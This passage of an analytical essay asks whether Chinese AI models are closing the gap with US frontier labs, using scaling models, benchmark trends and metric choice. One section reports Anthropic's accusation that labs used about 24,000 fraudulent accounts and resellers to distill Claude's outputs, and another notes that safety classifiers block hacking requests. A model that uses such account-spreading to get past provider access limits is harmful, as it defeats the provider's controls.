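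Followers also buy or rent more chips and build larger models. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and may be larger than some of the US models it beat on certain tests. Kimi K3's scores are therefore weak evidence that Moonshot found a way around the need for scale.

### The accusations of distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts.

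Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Ho reports that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were equally long, Moonshot got about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over one billion. Since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, MiniMax and Moonshot could have obtained enough to improve their models meaningfully. DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much of its general ability, although carefully chosen examples can help more than the same number of ordinary ones.

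The value of Claude's outputs also depends on their content, not just their volume. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers. Such grades can guide a model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and on using software tools.

Anthropic's evidence includes internet addresses, as well as request data that matched the profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check this evidence because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls, which it argued the campaigns undermine. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the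 three companies had responded publicly when the article was published.

The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

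Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the reply and reports that outside experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected that US officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

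Fable 5 first came out on June 9, so Xian's date of July 1 appears to be its re-release. Moonshot could therefore have begun collecting outputs about five weeks before it launched K3. That is too short to train such a large model from scratch, so K3's basic abilities can't have come from Fable 5, but it is long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model on Fable 5's answers. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

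The copyright objection concerns whether distillation is legal, not whether it improved K3. The public evidence suggests only that some Chinese companies probably trained on Claude's outputs and that this probably helped, but nobody outside those companies knows how much.

### Whether distillation explains weak hacking skills

A model that learns from a frontier model's answers should learn least about subjects the frontier model refuses to discuss. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this idea to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which did well on general tests but earned 32% of the points for writing browser exploits, compared with 76% for the leading US models. Anthropic's classifiers block most requests for advanced hacking, so training data collected from Claude would contain few examples of it. The US models were tested with their filters off, so the tests measured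 skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied through a public service.

The explanation is plausible, but K3 was also weak in mathematics, which Anthropic doesn't block. scaling01 notes that K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, in early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4 also did badly on abstract puzzles and on rewriting programs in another language. Open-weight models may do worse on hard, unfamiliar tasks whether or not anyone blocks them.

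A later model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also counts against the explanation. Epoch AI estimates that it was no further behind in hacking than open-weight models generally are on private benchmarks. It also seems to have come close to Mythos Preview in hacking. Mythos Preview was never open to the public, so Z.ai had little chance to copy its skill and probably developed much of GLM-5.3's through its own training.

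If filters do slow followers down, a classifier that keeps a security tester from using the frontier model's hacking skills would also make the open-weight alternative worse at hacking. Researchers could test this by comparing how far followers lag on equally difficult subjects, some blocked and some not, but none of these sources does so.

### The case for a closing gap

*Meek Models* predicts that the gap will shrink even if the largest companies keep increasing their spending. It compares a frontier developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Both start with that budget, which was enough to train a leading model in about 2017. Each year, a dollar buys both developers 1.4 times as much computation, and their algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

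With *C*<sub>0</sub> as the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, the difference in loss after *t* years is

Δ*L* = 1070 [(3.9<sup>*t*</sup> *C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.155</sup> − (14<sup>*t*</sup> *C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.155</sup>].

Both terms shrink toward zero, but the frontier developer's shrinks faster. The gap therefore grows at first, peaks after about three years and then closes, as the third column of the table shows. The last column keeps the other assumptions but, for illustration, has the small developer's algorithms improve only 1.8-fold a year.

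| Years from the start | Frontier developer's training budget | Gap in loss, equal algorithmic progress | Gap in loss, slower progress for the small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 0.10 |

After 15 years, the frontier developer spends 200 million times as much for almost no gain in predictive accuracy. Real followers such as Moonshot also increase their budgets, which should help them catch up sooner.

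Gundlach and colleagues' model has serious limits, several of which they acknowledge. It describes training on a fixed body of human text, while current AI models also use reinforcement learning and text generated by other models. Their data are also mixed. The best cheap-to-run models moved closer to the best models overall, but models with a fixed number of parameters seemed to keep the same distance or fall further behind.

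### The case for a widening gap

The last column of the table matters because algorithmic progress may not help everyone equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and measured how much compute each new method saved. Most of the new methods saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size. The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

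They extended these curves to the compute of large models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, of which 88% (on a logarithmic scale) came from changes that work better at larger scale. For a very small training run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain was perhaps only 20-fold. If future inventions follow the same pattern, the companies with the most compute will benefit most from them.

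The estimate is fragile, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about a millionfold increase in compute. It also has limited relevance to today's followers. Moonshot already uses transformers and trained Kimi K2.5 with hundreds of times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues used as their 2023 level, so it has already had most of the benefit. The gap widens further only if somebody invents another method whose advantage grows with scale, and if followers have too little compute to use it well.

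AI itself could also widen the gap. Leading labs can run more copies of better models to write code, plan experiments and look for new algorithms, and they can use a new model internally before anyone else has it. If that produces better models sooner, those models can speed up the next round of research, and the lead can grow even when the ratio of compute stays the same. In April 2026, Ho thought the effect was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. The leaders gain most from models they keep to themselves, since followers can also use released models for research. Kimi K3, for example, was about as good as Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

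Supply may matter more than either effect in the short run. Ho thinks the ratio of compute between US and Chinese companies has been fairly stable, which would explain why the capability gap has been stable too. Export controls and the US building boom could increase that ratio over the next two or three years.

### Why the choice of measure can reverse the forecast

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT group as *Meek Models*, shows that both forecasts can be right about the same models. It proves that a follower whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, but the leader can stay ahead forever on a measure with no limit.

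Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and the frontier model gets 1% of them wrong while a follower gets 2% wrong. On a ten-step task, they succeed 90% and 82% of the time. If both error rates then fall to a tenth, they succeed 99% and 98% of the time, and the gap shrinks from about nine points to one. But the longest task each can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693 for the frontier model, and from 34 to 346 for the follower. By that measure, the gap grows from about 35 steps to about 347.

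The follower would seem to have almost caught up if a user checked the model's work every hour, but would seem further behind than ever if the user left it to work for a week. For dangerous capabilities with a fixed threshold, such as guiding a beginner through a known procedure, the follower eventually reaches that threshold, so restricting its compute only delays it.

Fogelson and colleagues add that scale-dependent algorithms would not change which measures converge in the long run, but would delay convergence by making the frontier developer's effective compute grow faster. Convergence could take decades, and the leader's advantage usually grows before it shrinks, so a practitioner choosing a model for next year can't rely on it.

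Forecasts from recent scores show the same sensitivity. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, which runs from 0 to 100, but never did on Epoch AI's index, which has no upper limit. The limit doesn't fully explain the difference, because Moonshot and Z.ai still improved faster on Artificial Analysis's index after a correction for it. That index also gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which followers may find easier to train on.

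### Evidence that would separate the forecasts

The most useful missing data are how much compute each company uses for final training, experiments and synthetic data. Epoch AI has few reliable estimates for closed models released since early 2025. Better figures would help researchers examine whether followers are gaining because their share of compute is rising or because they use it better. If a follower with a constant tenth of the leader's compute kept closing the gap on private, difficult tests, that would support the optimistic forecast. Task length would be a particularly good measure because it has no upper limit.

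Researchers could also repeat the scaling experiments for newer methods, since Gundlach and colleagues stopped at inventions from 2023, before reasoning models. A lab could train models of several sizes with and without a new kind of reinforcement learning, and check whether the saving in compute grows with size. If it does, larger companies will gain more from the method. If the saving is constant, a follower can benefit in full as soon as it learns the method.

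To tell whether AI is speeding up the leading labs' research, outsiders would need to know how quickly each lab reduces the compute required to reach a fixed score. A rise in that rate at the leading labs alone would point to a widening gap, while a rise at all labs would suggest that released models help followers just as much.

If followers depend on distilling leaders' models, their progress should slow when leaders keep their best models private and speed up soon after a release. A developer could measure the effect of distillation directly by training the same model with and without another company's outputs, but a company accused of distillation has little reason to publish the result.

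In the summer of 2026, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on Epoch AI's index around March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model. The forecast's 90% range ran from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already matched Claude Fable 5.1 by November 2026. If a Chinese model scored 161 on Epoch AI's index before the end of December, it would mean that followers are catching up faster than their earlier trend implied.
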